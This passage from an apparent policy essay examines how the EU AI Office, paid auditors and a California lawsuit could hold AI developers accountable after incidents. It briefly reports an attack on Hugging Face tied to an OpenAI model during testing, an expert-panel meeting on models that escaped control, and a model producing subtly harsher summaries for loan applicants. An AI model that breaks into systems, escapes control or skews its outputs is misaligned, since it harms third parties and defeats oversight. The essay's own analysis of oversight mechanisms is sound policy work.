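Uuk is surely right about what the law ought to do, since a break-in does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But judges may be reluctant to uphold a large fine if the company's reading of the exemption was reasonable. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

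The Commission would have an easier case if a provider was testing a model that customers could already use, or a slightly altered version of one, because the provider of such a model has continuing duties to assess its risks, protect it and report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv. It may have done so only as a precaution, but the notification would make it somewhat harder for the company to argue later that the Act did not apply to the attack.

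The outcome matters less than the headlines suggest for businesses that use models through an API, because the exemption doesn't cover models already on the market, such as those that banks and hospitals buy. If the Commission lost, it would keep its authority over those models but could not use its powers on a new model until the provider released it. The Hugging Face attack shows how much can go wrong before release. By early September, another incident involving OpenAI's models had emerged, this one directed at a German website.

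### Forty people and more than thirty companies

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

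Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. The AI Office's total staff is close to that number, but it includes people who promote innovation and do other jobs. If the safety unit does most of the supervision, it would have to grow roughly fourfold. Staff in other units help, for instance with copyright, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

Suppose four people need three weeks to read one company's reply to a first request, check it against the company's documents and draft further questions. Thirty replies would then take 360 person-weeks, or nine weeks for a team of 40 that did nothing else. The unit could manage that once or twice a year, but could hardly do it while also evaluating several models and defending a fine in court against companies that can hire as many lawyers as they like.

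The office can call on outside help from the Scientific Panel, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But most of the panel's members work in academia, and Christoph considers the pool of independent people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models even smaller than the office's own staff.

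Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The law's heaviest duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made other platforms take the law more seriously.

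If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic by January, it will have moved about as fast as its platform team did. But the platform team was larger and could draw on long experience of competition cases, and the law lets the Commission fine platforms up to 6% of their turnover, twice the limit for model providers. The AI Office and the platform team share the advantage that the Commission enforces both laws itself, which avoids the delays caused by leaving data protection cases to 27 countries' authorities.

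Lawmakers have expanded the AI Office's role, and it now supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission, the office must enforce the Act's bans on manipulative systems for these products, along with its rule that chatbots identify themselves as AI.

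If ChatGPT misleads people, the cause may lie in the model, and this arrangement lets one office trace the problem there without writing to an authority in another country. But consumer products attract many complaints, and an office that has to answer them may have less time for a fault that affects thousands of businesses and that nobody has complained about.

The Commission's AI Office has a small staff and could spend less time on providers that cooperate. The Commission has told companies that they can expect more trust if they sign its Code of Practice and more requests for information if they don't. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and Meta is the best-known company that has not. This approach is sensible, provided the office occasionally checks a company it trusts.

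Even with more staff, the Commission would face political pressure. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Nearly all the leading providers are American, so the Commission has to consider whether fining one would cost European exporters more than it was worth. A provider that expects the Commission to hesitate has less reason to comply.

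### Auditors that the companies pay

Governments can also require providers to hire independent auditors. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

The federal government wants auditors sooner but is relying on voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

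The auditors are therefore supposed to start a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards that companies must meet. If the standards are ready on time, this will do little harm, since an auditor can spend the first weeks learning how the company works. If the standards are late or vague, each auditor will have to agree with its client on what to check.

Auditing firms are attractive because they can grow faster than a government office. They can pay engineers close to what AI companies pay, while a public authority usually can't. An auditor that visits several developers also learns what good practice looks like, and may notice that one company keeps far worse records than the others. A regulator with 40 people can read 30 audit reports much faster than it can carry out 30 inspections.

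The company being inspected chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report may therefore lose the client, and one with a reputation for harsh reports may not find another. Financial auditing has the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from it, and both companies collapsed after the accounts turned out to be misleading.

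Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran in Gujarat, India, and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher.

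For some of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a developer has assessed its model's risks properly, so AI auditors would have even more room to be lenient without obviously lying.

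A government could copy most of this design. It could collect a fee from each large developer, choose the auditor itself, and receive the report at the same time as the developer. It could also recheck some of the audits. If it rechecked one in five, chosen at random, and always spotted a report that was too lenient, an auditor that was too lenient with three clients a year would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3) of getting caught each year. That might be enough to deter a firm whose whole business depends on its reputation.

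Many of the people who know these models best learned about them by working with the companies, which complicates any requirement that auditors be independent. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, its rules require it to consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Applying a similar rule strictly to auditors could exclude much of the expertise that makes outside audits attractive. It would be more practical to let auditors work for the industry but forbid them to sell other services to a company they audit, and to require them to stop auditing that company after a few years.

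Even an honest annual audit can quickly go out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an audit that finished in between would not have covered the newer model. Auditors are better placed to check whether a developer routinely runs the tests it promised, keeps the results, repairs the weaknesses that outsiders report, and seals its test environments. An audit of the test environments before July might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

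### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over that attack, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

A lawsuit avoids some of the obstacles facing the Commission. The central question in California's allegation is whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger and done more to prevent it, and the answer presumably doesn't depend on whether the model was already on sale. The state can also hire experts for one case instead of keeping a permanent staff of model evaluators. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to produce internal records and its employees to testify under oath.

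If such records showed that managers had ignored engineers' warnings about the test environment, auditors and regulators outside California would know what to look for at other companies. A settlement could keep the records private, though it might get OpenAI to improve its safeguards years before a judgment would.

But a court usually has to wait for somebody to sue, and people sue only over harm they know about. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken into its systems, but a loan applicant who lost out because of a slightly harsher summary would probably never find out, and neither would the attorney general.
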